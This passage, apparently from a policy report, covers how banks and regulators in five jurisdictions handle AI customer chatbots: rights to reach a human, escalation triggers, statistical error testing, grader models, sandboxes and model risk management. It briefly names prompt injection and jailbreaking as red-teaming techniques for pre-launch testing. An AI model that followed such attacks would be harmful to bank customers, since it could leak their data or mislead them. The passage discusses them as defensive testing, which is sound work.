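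The directive is also less useful to existing customers, because when a contract consists of an initial agreement followed by a series of operations, the rules apply only to the initial agreement. The preamble gives opening a bank account as an example of an agreement, and deposits and withdrawals as examples of operations. The customer with the unrecognised £400 payment would probably have to argue that the payment amounted to a major difficulty with the account itself. The fraud victim could have to wait until Monday, because the bank need only provide a person during business hours. The directive sets no maximum waiting time and does not require the person to have the power to fix anything.

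Consumers rely on their own country's version of the directive. Germany, for example, amended its civil code and its insurance contract law. Member states can adapt how firms give explanations but generally cannot add stricter rules on matters the directive covers. They can still regulate customer service more broadly. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that stops large companies from relying on automated customer service alone and gives them a year to adapt. Its effect on banks will depend on how it fits with Spain's separate rules on financial complaints. The directive's right is less than six months old, so courts have had little time to decide what counts as a justified case.

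EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a payment services regulation that would fill part of the gap by requiring payment firms, after a transition period, to offer human customer support and not just chatbots. EU data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention, but only in fully automated decisions with serious effects. It therefore rarely covers a chat, and did not in the bunq case.

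### Support and vulnerable customers in the UK

British customers have no specific right to speak to a person. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm's support must meet its customers' needs and must not put unreasonable barriers in their way. The FCA does not require every firm to run a telephone line, so a chat-only service can comply if it works for the people who use it. The duty covers all three of the Friday evening customers, whatever product they hold and whenever they write. But the FCA usually learns that support has failed only after many customers have had trouble.

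The duty is more demanding for vulnerable customers. The FCA's 2021 guidance defines them as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm does not take appropriate care. Illness, bereavement, debt and poor digital skills can make someone vulnerable, and people move in and out of these circumstances.

Disclosing a problem often does not lead to help. MoneyAge's *FCA encourages vulnerable customers to ‘open up’ to firms* reports FCA survey figures on vulnerable customers who told their firm about their circumstances. Of these, 74% said that staff asked the right questions, but only 58% said the firm took action to provide the support they needed. In the same data, 44% of vulnerable customers reported a negative experience with a financial firm, compared with 42% of others. That gap is small, though the FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers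 in vulnerable circumstances* describes particular difficulties for people who are vulnerable in several ways at once.

When the FCA asked firms how they adapted products and services for vulnerable customers, many described how they identified these customers but said less about what they did next (Tuahene, 2026, *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*). A bank could use a chatbot to detect distress and still fail the customer if nobody is available to respond.

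The FCA's October 2026 examples cover vulnerable customers but do not add a right to speak to a person. Their emphasis on comparing results across groups suggests it would be useful to check whether vulnerable customers wait longer for staff and abandon the chat more often than other customers do.

### South Korea and Singapore

Korean law focuses on decisions. The AI Basic Act requires human oversight of high-impact AI, which includes loan screening, and the data protection law lets people challenge significant decisions made entirely by machine and have a person review them. The FSC's guideline treats AI as an aid to staff, who remain responsible for the outcome. These protections do little for a customer stuck in a chat about a late payment, because they have not yet received a decision.

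The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects firms to give people a way to appeal against AI decisions, under its voluntary FEAT principles. Its rules on scams are stricter. Since December 2024, the Shared Responsibility Framework has required banks to provide a 24-hour channel for reporting scams and a feature that lets customers block their own accounts. A bank that fails in these duties must cover the customer's loss from certain phishing scams. The framework does not require a person to answer, and it excludes payments that the victim authorised, so the customer who believed the fake police officer might not qualify. But it gives banks a more direct financial reason to keep the channel working on a Friday night than a general duty to provide good support does.

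### What sets off a transfer

None of the five jurisdictions prescribes in detail when a chatbot must hand a customer to staff, so firms design the triggers themselves. The consultancy PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* (2025) recommends automatic transfers when the chatbot's confidence is low or the customer shows emotional stress or signs of vulnerability. A bank also needs triggers for requests to speak to a person, complaints and high-stakes cases.

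| Trigger | Example | How the software detects it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Let me talk to someone" | A button, keywords or the model itself | The chatbot offers another help page first |
| Distress or vulnerability | "I lost my job and I can't cope" | Keywords or a classifier | The customer stays calm: "What happens if I pay nothing this month?" |
| Complaint | "You told me this was free" | A classifier | The chatbot answers it as a question about charges |
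| Low confidence | A question the bank's documents do not cover | Scores from the search or a checking model | The model gives a wrong answer with a high score |
| High stakes | "Someone is emptying my account" | A fixed list of topics | The customer does not yet realise it is fraud |

A customer's request for a human is the easiest trigger to get right, because a button that stays on the screen needs no AI. Firms may hesitate to offer the button because many customers would press it straight away. They could show it only when the topic is a dispute, a debt or fraud, but customers whose topic the software misclassifies would not see it. Showing it to everyone takes more staff time but avoids that error.

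Distress is harder to detect. Stevens (2026), in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice*, describes a mystery shopping exercise by the charity Money and Mental Health. The shopper told a bank's in-app chat that they were struggling with their mental health and that it was affecting their spending. The chatbot recognised this within about a minute and passed them to an adviser. When the shopper said they were not comfortable using the telephone, the adviser moved the chat to a specialist team without the shopper having to repeat their story.

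The exercise was a single conversation at a bank that had worked with the charity for years, and the shopper stated the problem openly, which many customers do not do. It is therefore closer to a best case than to a typical one, but it shows that a chatbot can speed up access to help. In a separate FCA review that Stevens discusses, one firm used AI to recognise keywords in its chat service and cut its response times significantly. Stevens thinks this was probably the routing software that call centres have used for more than a decade, not generative AI. If so, a bank does not need a language model to catch the most obvious signs that a customer needs help.

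### What the member of staff receives

In a good transfer, the customer does not have to start again. The adviser receives the full conversation, the customer's verified identity, the reason for the transfer, and the passages the chatbot used. If the loan customer objects to the £90 charge, the adviser can find the March chat, see what went wrong, and log a complaint.

Many advisers will not have time to read a long transcript, so a firm may use a language model to summarise it. The summary can pass the chatbot's mistake on to the adviser. For example, "Customer queries £90 charge; loan has no early-repayment charge" presents the chatbot's wrong answer as a fact about the loan. A summary could equally say "Customer was told about the charge" when the chatbot had said there was none. To prevent both errors, the summary should attribute each claim to the customer, the chatbot or the bank's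 records, and link to the original words.

Staff can also repeat the error. If an adviser searches the same document library and finds the same expired fee sheet, the customer will hear the wrong answer twice and have more reason to believe it. An adviser handling a disputed answer should therefore check the customer's contract rather than the tool that produced the answer.

### Queues and incentives

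Customers can also get stuck when a chatbot transfers them to a queue that nobody answers. Suppose the imaginary bank's chatbot handles 1,000 conversations a day and transfers 15.5% of them, the rate implied by the FinRAG figures for the American credit union. At 12 minutes each, those 155 transfers take 31 hours of staff time. If the bank makes its triggers more sensitive and transfers 25%, the work rises to 50 hours. With only 31 hours of staff time available, more than a third of the transferred customers will not get through that day, including some the new triggers were meant to help. The bank therefore has to add staff or put fraud and debt cases at the front of the queue.

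Firms often judge chatbots by containment, the share of conversations that end without involving staff. Containment rises when the chatbot solves more problems, but also when more customers give up, so a manager with a containment target has a reason to hide the button that connects customers to a person. A better measure would count the customers who asked for a person and record how many reached one, how long it took, and whether they had to come back about the same problem.

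Following up matters because improvements can fail unnoticed. Stevens also describes a firm in the FCA's review that had changed its live chat service after finding problems, but was still passing customers between advisers and did not always resolve complex issues the first time. The three customers on Friday evening need an adviser with the authority to open the dispute, rearrange the loan payment or try to stop the £6,000, because an adviser without it can only transfer them again.

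## Testing a chatbot before customers use it

The imaginary bank can find many of these failures before launch by testing the chatbot on customers' questions. A sensible programme starts with a set of questions and agreed answers, then adds attacks and comparisons between groups of customers. Staff try the chatbot next, and then a small share of customers do.

### Questions, answers and marking

The best test questions are the ones customers have already asked. The bank could take a random sample of 3,000 from last year's chats, emails and recorded calls, remove the names and account numbers, and keep the original wording. Tidying "loan early pay charge??" into a full sentence would make the test easier than real use. Calls belong in the sample because many customers learned to type keywords to the old scripted bot and will probably write longer messages to a chatbot that can understand them.

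A random sample contains few questions on rare subjects. If 1% of messages concern fraud, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them, too few to measure the error rate on fraud reliably. The bank can add several hundred questions on fraud, debt and bereavement, then weight the results to match the normal mix of messages when it calculates an overall error rate.

Someone who knows the product then writes a reference answer to each question, listing what a good reply must and must not contain. For the early-repayment question, the reply must either ask when the customer signed the loan or give the rule for both periods. It must mention that insurance sold with the loan ends on the same day as the loan, and it must not say "no charge" without qualification. The writer should note the clause that supports the answer and the date to check it again. If two people write reference answers separately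 and disagree, the bank's policy is probably unclear to its own staff.

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which ten banks helped to write, calls such a collection a "golden dataset" and advises banks to keep adding to it.

Markers should grade errors by the harm they could do, because a count that treats a clumsy sentence and a lost £6,000 alike is of little use. One possible scale is:

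| Grade | Effect on the customer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The reply is correct and complete |
| 1 | Wasted time | "Please check your loan agreement" |
| 2 | A modest loss | A customer who borrowed in 2021 reads "there is no charge" |
| 3 | A large or permanent loss | A fraud victim reads that the bank will look into it on Monday |

The bank could treat grades 2 and 3 as harmful and apply its launch limit to them. It should report needless refusals separately, because a chatbot that refused every question would make no harmful statements and so would meet the limit.

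### What a clean result proves

If a bank tests a chatbot on 300 randomly drawn questions and finds no harmful errors, the true rate of harmful errors could still be above zero. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 99% chance of avoiding one on any single question, and a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of avoiding one on all 300.

Statisticians usually report the highest error rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of questions, that rate solves

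(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, 300 clean answers show only that the rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a million chats would produce 10,000 harmful answers. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 clean answers, and a million chats could still produce up to 1,000 harmful ones.

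If a bank finds one harmful error in the test, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. With two errors, it rises to about 6.3/*n*. A bank that finds one error would need roughly 4,700 questions to support the same claim of 0.1%.

Firms can easily invalidate this calculation by accident. If developers fix the errors they find and run the same 300 questions again, a clean result shows only that they fixed those errors. Using new questions each time helps, but repeated attempts still make a lucky pass more likely. A chatbot with a 1% error rate answers 300 questions without an error about 5% of the time, so if the bank tests five equally bad versions, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass. The bank should keep a set of test questions that the developers never see, and the person who approves the launch should see the result of every attempt.

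The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the bank writes 300 questions and rewords each one ten times to reach 3,000. A chatbot that misunderstands one version will often misunderstand the others. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of questions as

3,000 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* runs from 0, if the versions pass or fail independently, to 1, if they always pass or fail together. At a *ρ* of 0.5, the 3,000 questions are worth about 545, and a clean result shows only that the rate is below about 0.55%. Saturn's test of general-purpose chatbots, which put each of its 121 questions to every model five times, was a good way to measure how much the answers varied, but its repeats did not count as five times as many questions.

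### When a model does the marking

A person who takes five minutes per answer needs 250 hours to mark 3,000 of them. Many firms prefer to use a second language model, called a grader, to compare each reply with the reference answer. Like the checking model described earlier, the grader misses some errors and flags some correct replies as wrong.

Suppose 2% of the chatbot's answers are harmful. The grader catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones. It will report

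(0.90 × 2%) + (0.03 × 98%) = 1.8% + 2.94% ≈ 4.7%,

more than double the true rate. The bank can work backwards if it knows how often the grader is wrong. If *r* is the reported rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*) = (4.74% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) = 2%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

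The correction is only as accurate as the figures used in it. To measure *f*, staff must read a set of good answers and count how many the grader flags. If they read 500 and the grader flags 15, the true value of *f* could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 4.5%. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 3.7%, so the chatbot could be either fairly good or bad.

Having people read only the flagged answers is usually better. Out of 3,000 answers, the grader in this example would flag about 142, which would take staff 12 hours to read. They would confirm 54 as harmful and dismiss 88. Dividing 54 by the 90% catch rate gives 60 harmful answers, or 2%, and this estimate no longer depends on the false-alarm rate. If staff confirm no harmful answers among 3,000, the same adjustment puts the upper limit on the harmful share at 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.9), or 0.11%, because the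 grader may have missed some.

To check whether the catch rate is 90%, the bank still needs answers known to be wrong, and a good chatbot produces few. The KakaoBank researchers inserted errors themselves, but planted errors may be easier to spot than a chatbot's own. A grader can also miss the same errors the chatbot makes. If both models learned from the same web pages about British mortgages, the grader may accept a 10% repayment allowance as normal when it is wrong. A grader given the reference answer should make this mistake less often.

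### Attackers and customer groups

Few customers in a random sample will be trying to break the chatbot, so the bank needs testers who will, a practice security specialists call red teaming. The Singapore handbook notes that teams other than the developers often do it, and recommends doing it before launch and at intervals afterwards. It lists techniques including prompt injection, which inserts the attacker's instructions into text that the model processes, and jailbreaking, which gets a model to ignore its rules. It suggests starting with a small set of attacks and gradually making them broader and more complex, with a language model generating extra versions.

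Some of the most useful adversarial test questions are ones that honest customers ask. For example, "Since there's no charge, should I repay today?" wrongly assumes that repayment is free, and the chatbot should correct that. In the 2025 Which? test, ChatGPT and Copilot both failed to correct a false claim in a question.

Attack results need a separate score so that they do not distort the error rate for ordinary questions. An attack that works on average once in 100 tries will usually fail every time for a tester who tries it ten times, but someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bank should record how many attempts each attack needed and what the attacker got, because revealing another customer's balance is a serious breach, while a rude poem about the bank is only embarrassing.

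An average can also hide poor results for some customers. If the chatbot fails 1.8% of the time for 90% of customers and 4% of the time for the rest, the overall rate is still about 2%. The FCA's October examples include comparing customer groups, which the bank can do by asking the same question in several styles, such as fluent English, limited English, dictated speech, and a long, anxious message with the question buried in the middle. Since only the wording differs, any gap in the results must come from the wording or from chance.

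PwC suggests simulating customers, including vulnerable ones. This is cheap, but a language model may write a distressed customer's messages much more clearly and openly than a real customer would. The bank should compare the simulated messages with real ones, or ask people with relevant experience to write test messages.

Comparing error rates between groups takes many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 1,140 questions for each group. If it compares ten groups that don't actually differ, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to differ. The bank should choose the groups in advance and retest any apparent gap on new questions.

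### Staff pilot and limited launch

Staff are useful early testers because they often notice wrong answers, but they can't fully stand in for customers because they know the products and use the bank's own terms. The bank learns more from a pilot in which the chatbot drafts replies to real customers and call-centre staff correct them before sending, since each correction identifies an error on a question a customer asked. Busy staff may approve drafts without reading them closely, so someone should also review a sample of the replies that staff sent unchanged.

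For the limited launch, the bank might offer the chatbot to 2% of its customers, only for questions about loans and only when advisers are available. The bank should decide beforehand what would make it stop. Suppose reviewers read a random 3,000 of the first 20,000 chats, and the bank agrees to pause if they find eight or more harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, reviewers would expect to find three, and the bank would pause unnecessarily about 1% of the time. If the rate is 0.5%, they would expect to find 15, and the bank would pause about 98% of the time. At that higher rate, the chatbot would have given about 100 harmful answers in the first 20,000 chats, compared with 5,000 if the bank had skipped the limited launch and run a million chats.

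A rule agreed in advance is valuable mainly because it makes it harder for the bank to excuse bad test results. By the time reviewers have found nine harmful answers, the bank has announced the chatbot and may have cut call-centre shifts, so it will be tempted to decide that nine is acceptable.

Even a careful test relies on two assumptions that will fail in live use. The first is that customers will keep asking the same mix of questions. But when interest rates change or a scam makes the news, thousands of people suddenly ask about something that made up a tiny part of the test. The second is that errors occur independently. But if a fee sheet has expired, the chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about that fee, so a bank with a 0.1% error rate may see almost no errors for months and then 2,000 in a week.

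The chatbot also changes whenever the provider updates the model or staff edit a document. Most test questions stand alone, whereas customers ask follow-up questions, change the subject and refer to earlier messages. The bank can write multi-step test conversations, but it has to guess how customers would respond to replies the chatbot has not yet given. A test result therefore describes only how one version of the chatbot answered one set of questions.

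### What supervisors offer

The UK has the most developed programme for testing AI in finance, with two schemes run by the FCA. The FCA set up the Supercharged Sandbox with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, and says it is for firms still in the discovery and experiment phase. It gives them computing power and data. AI Live Testing is for firms with mature prototypes that they intend to launch soon, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). These firms test in live markets with support from FCA staff and from Advai, a London company that specialises in AI testing.

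The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms. Seven joined the first, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) named eight for the second, including Barclays, UBS and Experian. Scottish Widows, the pensions and insurance arm of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both, so 14 firms have taken part.

Several of the projects resemble the imaginary bank's chatbot. According to PwC, the first group's uses include complaints handling, support for financial advice, debt resolution, and help with spending and saving decisions. Firms in the second group are testing targeted support for investments, explanations of customers' credit scores, and agents that make payments. Their tests began in April 2026 and will end this month.

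The FCA will publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. It would be most useful if it included error rates, the number of questions they were based on and each firm's definition of an error.

Joining the UK FCA's AI live testing service does not give a firm regulatory approval. The Royal Statistical Society supported that approach in its response to the proposal but warned that firms might treat participation as approval despite disclaimers. It also wanted more focus on evaluating the models themselves. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* mentions firms' practical worries about data quality, the complexity of running AI systems, and the difficulty of seeing inside models that other companies supply.

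South Korea's scheme began as a way to exempt financial firms from a rule that they keep their internal systems separate from the internet. The authorities introduced the rule after cyberattacks in 2013, and it made it almost impossible for firms to use a language model running on someone else's computers. In August 2024 the FSC announced that firms could apply for exemptions through its innovative financial services sandbox. The 2019 law behind the sandbox lets the FSC exempt a service from particular rules for up to two years and renew the exemption for up to two more. In December 2024 the FSC approved ten generative AI services from nine firms, including assistants for customers.

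The conditions mainly concern security. Firms have to protect the data they send to the model, and the Financial Supervisory Service and the Financial Security Institute, an industry security body, check their arrangements. The law also makes a firm in the sandbox compensate customers harmed by its service, unless the firm proves that it was not at fault. This gives the firm a reason to test for wrong answers, but an exemption only means that the authorities accepted its security plan. It doesn't mean that they measured the chatbot's error rate. The trial of payment agents that starts in January will use the same kind of sandbox.

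Singapore offers firms written advice instead of a supervised trial. The MindForge toolkit, which MAS released in March 2026, covers ordinary AI, generative AI and agents. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit's main handbook, whose four parts cover governance, identifying and ranking risks, controls over a system's life, and the skills and infrastructure a firm needs. A supplement contains case studies of individual institutions, and MAS plans to update the handbook to reflect its supervisory expectations.

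A companion volume for executives sets out 17 considerations. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, before launching an AI system, firms should build in guardrails with relevant metrics, test thoroughly, prepare monitoring and contingency plans, and consider "risk-informed deployment options". These options presumably include a limited launch. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* reports that an earlier MAS paper also encouraged independent validation or peer review before deployment, depending on the risk.

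The banking association's handbook is more specific about tests, recommending nine kinds of guardrail and rating how hard each one is to put in place. A simple internal tool may need only a few, while a complex system that deals with customers may need all nine. The handbook advises banks not to introduce a system if the necessary guardrails cost more than the system is worth.

The lack of a case study on customer chatbots matters because an employee who receives a bad summary can compare it with the original before anyone acts on it. The handbook suggests that a person might check every output in some high-risk uses, in real time or afterwards, but a chatbot loses most of its purpose if a person has to approve each reply first. The imaginary bank would have to make up for the missing check with a larger question set, a stricter guardrail or a narrower range of topics.

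In the EU, the AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox where companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The Digital Omnibus extended the original deadline of August 2026. Spain started early, with a pilot for 12 high-risk systems. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act for what happens in the sandbox. It also receives a written report, which it can use as evidence that it complies. The report covers compliance with the AI Act, though, and that Act places few duties on an ordinary service chatbot beyond telling customers that it is a machine.

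The United States has no close federal equivalent of AI Live Testing. Utah and Texas have programmes that relax some state rules for companies testing AI, but neither state can waive federal consumer law. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would have federal financial regulators run their own programmes for AI test projects. For now, American banks mostly test on their own and show the results to their examiners.

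| | What the firm gets | Who decides what counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Technical and regulatory support, during early experiments or live tests | The firm |
| South Korea | A temporary exemption from particular rules | The authorities for security, the firm for accuracy |
| Singapore | Handbooks and case studies | The firm, which should set its own standards |
| EU | Supervised testing, a written report and protection from AI Act fines | The firm, which must set thresholds in advance if the system is high-risk |
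| US | Relief from some state rules in a few states | The firm |

### Whether to set a pass mark

No supervisor in the five jurisdictions has set a maximum error rate for customer chatbots. The Singapore handbook describes validation as checking whether a model meets a "threshold of performance". It tells banks to set common standards for the tests that systems must pass, but lets each bank choose the threshold. PwC also advises British firms to set their own quality thresholds.

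The EU comes closest to a legal requirement. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers must define these before testing, but the Act does not set the values. The rule will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, but not to a chatbot that answers questions about charges.

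Financial supervisors do set numerical tests elsewhere. Since the 1990s, international bank capital standards have included one for models that forecast trading losses. The model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, and supervisors count how often the bank exceeds it in 250 days. Up to four times is acceptable. Between five and nine, the bank usually has to hold more capital, and at ten or more the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong. Even with an accurate model, losses will exceed the estimate five or more times in about 11% of years, so the standard increases the consequences gradually.

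A similar test for chatbots would have several advantages. The team that builds a chatbot usually wants to launch it, and would find it harder to relax an outside limit just before launch. Customers of careless firms would have some protection. Senior managers would know what they had to achieve, which they currently do not. LawFuel reports that firms have struggled to work out how existing rules apply to new uses of AI, though they welcome the FCA's decision not to write special rules for AI.

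Unlike a trading desk's daily loss, a chatbot's error rate depends on what counts as an error, and there is no agreed definition. Counting only hallucinations roughly halves the error rate in the KakaoBank field test. A firm facing a 1% limit could meet it without helping customers, by choosing a narrower definition of error, testing easier questions or making its chatbot refuse more often.

A single error limit would also be wrong for most subjects. A 1% error rate may be tolerable for questions about branch opening hours but is far too high for customers reporting fraud. Ryt Bank in Malaysia already sets a stricter limit for payments than for common questions. Models have improved so fast that a limit that seemed demanding in 2025 may now be too lenient.

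A strict limit on harmful errors is hard to test fairly without a large sample. Suppose a supervisor required a chatbot to answer 3,000 questions without a harmful error, to show that its harmful error rate is below 0.1%. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass only 5% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.01% would still fail about one time in four. A fairer test of the same claim would use 10,000 questions and allow up to four harmful errors. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.02% would pass that test about 95% of the time. But marking 10,000 answers by hand would take more than 800 hours, which a large bank can afford and a local broker cannot.

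Supervisors would do better to standardise how firms measure chatbot errors before setting any limits. They could define a harmful error, require firms to report the number of test questions, the observed error rate and its upper bound, and ask how often the chatbot needlessly refuses to answer. Each firm would write down its own threshold before testing, as the EU will require for high-risk systems. Supervisors could later set numerical limits for a few subjects where the right answer is clear and a mistake is costly, such as whether a fraud report reaches a person or whether the chatbot quotes the charge in the customer's own contract.

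Any such limit should also take account of how often call-centre staff make the same mistakes, or it could keep out chatbots that are more accurate than the staff. To compare the two, a supervisor could ask a few large banks to put the same questions, without warning, to their staff and their chatbots, and to have the same people mark both sets of answers.

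## Model risk management for language models

A test describes one version of a chatbot, but a bank may run that chatbot for years while its documents, its customers' questions and the language model all change. Banks already manage software they rely on for long periods through what supervisors call model risk management, which consists of listing, ranking, checking, approving and monitoring the models a firm uses. The best-known version comes from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the American agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative AI.

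### The classic cycle

In 2011 the two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model can do damage if it contains an error, and even a sound model can do damage if staff use it for the wrong job. To catch both problems, the agencies asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive and skill to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

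Suppose the imaginary bank builds a model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to fall three months behind within a year. The model would go through six steps:

1. Inventory. The bank enters the model in a central list with its owner, purpose, data sources and current version.
2. Ranking. The model helps decide on £400 million of lending a year, so it goes in the top tier. A model that forecasts visits to branches goes in the bottom tier and gets a lighter check.
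3. Documentation. The developers describe the 200,000 past loans they used, explain why they chose each variable, and state the model's limits, for example that the data include few self-employed borrowers.
4. Independent validation. Staff who did not build the model, and who have no stake in its approval, examine its logic and data and compare its forecasts with what happened to real loans.
5. Approval. A committee allows the bank to use the model for loans of up to £25,000 but not for mortgages.
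6. Monitoring. The bank keeps comparing forecasts with results, studies the cases in which loan officers overrule the score, reviews the model at least once a year, and validates it again after any material change.

Validation works well here because lenders can eventually compare the model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid on time. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% risk of falling behind, about 200 should do so. Chance would rarely push the number outside 170 to 230, so a count of 290 would mean the model underestimates risk.

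### Where a chatbot strains the cycle

The first difficulty is the inventory, because the loan chatbot contains several models. One finds passages in the bank's documents, another writes the answer, a third sorts messages by topic and a fourth checks the draft. The bank may also use the answer-writing model to summarise telephone calls. Because the risk depends on the use, the bank would do better to list each use, with its components and their versions under it, than to list each model once. It could then also find every affected service when a provider announces that it is retiring a version.

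A bank can rank a credit model's importance fairly easily, since the amount of lending it influences is a reasonable measure. Chatbots have no comparable measure. If a chatbot handles a million chats a year, most will concern things like passwords and opening hours, and the average harm from a bad reply will be tiny. But if 1% concern fraud, a bad reply in any of those 10,000 chats could cost a customer their savings. The bank could rank each topic separately and check fraud answers much more strictly, provided the software recognises the topic reliably.

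A bank's documentation of its language model will have a large gap because the bank does not know what text the model learned from. The developers of a credit model would know if their data included few self-employed borrowers. The bank cannot tell whether its language model's training text included other lenders' fee pages or the answers to a published test. If it included the answers, a high score on that test may reflect memory. The bank can document only what it controls, such as the standing instructions, the document library, the guardrail settings and the versions in use.

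A committee approves a model for a specific use. If it approves a credit model but not for mortgages, the bank can enforce that limit because staff decide when to run the model. Customers decide what to ask a chatbot, so a committee that approves one only for loan questions has to rely on guardrails to enforce the limit. Validators therefore need to test the guardrails as well as the chatbot's answers.

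Monitoring a model depends on controlling changes to it. The 2011 guidance called on banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change. A bank that licenses a language model cannot do this, because the provider's engineers alter it and may not announce every change. Even when the bank learns of each new version, an annual review is too slow for a product that changes several times a year.

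The agencies also relied on a model's users to notice its mistakes, and treated frequent overrides as a sign that the model needed rebuilding. A loan officer who distrusts a score can override it, but a chatbot's user is a customer who asks because they do not know the answer, and so may not notice a mistake.

### Validating a language model

None of this makes independent validation impossible, but validators have to change their methods.

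A chatbot can answer the early-repayment question equally well by asking when the customer signed the loan or by briefly stating both rules. Validators therefore have to judge the content of a reply, whatever its wording, against the reference answers described in the previous section. This work requires product specialists and complaints staff as well as statisticians.

The same question can also produce different replies, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from likely candidates. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one time in 20 will probably pass when a validator asks it once, and will then mislead about 100 of every 2,000 customers who ask. Validators should ask the most important questions repeatedly. The bank can often reduce the randomness, but this makes the chatbot more consistent, not more accurate, and a wrong answer may then reach every customer who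 uses the same words.

The 2011 guidance recommended changing a model's inputs slightly, since a large jump in the output can reveal an unstable model. This test is simple for a credit score, which an extra £100 of income should barely move. For a chatbot, the validator has to decide in advance which changes should matter. Replacing "pay off" with "repay" should not change the substance of the answer, but replacing "2024" with "2023" should change it from no charge to a charge. A validator can write several hundred pairs of both kinds and count how often the answer changes when it shouldn't or fails to change when it should.

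Validators should also test the parts separately. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 95% of questions. With the right passage the language model gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and without it 20% of the time. The share of wrong answers is then

(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 20%) = 0.95% + 1% = 1.95%.

More than half of the errors come from the 5% of questions on which the search failed. Halving the language model's errors when it has the right passage would reduce the total error rate to about 1.5%. Raising the search's success rate from 95% to 99% would reduce it to about 1.2%. A bank that tested only the finished chatbot could not tell which improvement would reduce errors more.

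Banks can apply what the agencies called outcomes analysis, the comparison of forecasts with real results, to some chatbot answers. A bank can match every chat that quotes a charge with the charge it later took from the same customer. For the loan customer, the match would turn up a reply of "no charge" in March followed by a £90 deduction. The check covers only answers about money that changes hands, but it costs little and does not depend on complaints, which is useful because customers rarely report a wrong answer.

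Validators can also compare the chatbot with a second language model at low cost, but the two may make the same errors. The agencies warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank false comfort, and that banks should not rely on a model's developer as the sole judge of its quality. For a rented model, the developers include the provider, so validators should treat the provider's own test results as a starting point.

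Full validation may also take too long to repeat after every change. If it takes two months and three of the chatbot's components each change once a year, validators would spend half the year on one chatbot. Most banks will need a full validation before launch and after major changes, and a shorter test after other changes. For the shorter test, banks can run the old and new versions side by side, as the 2011 guidance suggested. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 3,000 questions, and the new one corrects 40 of those errors but makes 15 new ones. The total falls to 35, but if ten of the new errors concern fraud, the bank should keep the old version until it has fixed them.

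### The American revision of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, keeps most of the cycle but is less strict about it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They dropped the minimum of one review a year and let each bank decide how often to check its models. They also promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices.

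In a footnote, the agencies called generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excluded both from the guidance. They added that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for anything the document does not cover. Banks can therefore no longer use the guidance as a template for managing chatbots, but the agencies did not say that chatbots need no controls.

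The exclusion covers only part of the imaginary bank's chatbot. The guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it probably covers the software that sorts messages by topic, and perhaps the search model, but not the model that writes the answers. The bank's old scripted bot is also outside the guidance, because the agencies excluded fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that followed the document literally would validate the software that recognises a question about charges but not the model that states the charge.

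Whether a chatbot ever counted as a model under SR 11-7 is debatable. The 2011 definition required quantitative output, and although a language model calculates probabilities, the customer receives text. The agencies also wrote in 2011 that approaches outside the definition should go through a rigorous control process, which is close to the 2026 footnote. The exclusion may therefore have changed little on paper, but it left some banks without an answer they wanted. In October 2025, CBA (2025), a trade group for American consumer banks, said that the principles in the model risk guidance should apply to banks' adoption of AI and asked the regulators to clarify how.

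The definition of model risk also narrowed. The 2011 version covered adverse consequences generally, including damage to a bank's reputation, whereas the 2026 version covers adverse financial consequences. A wrong answer that costs a customer £90 has little financial effect on the bank, so this framework would have protected customers only weakly even if the agencies had kept chatbots in scope.

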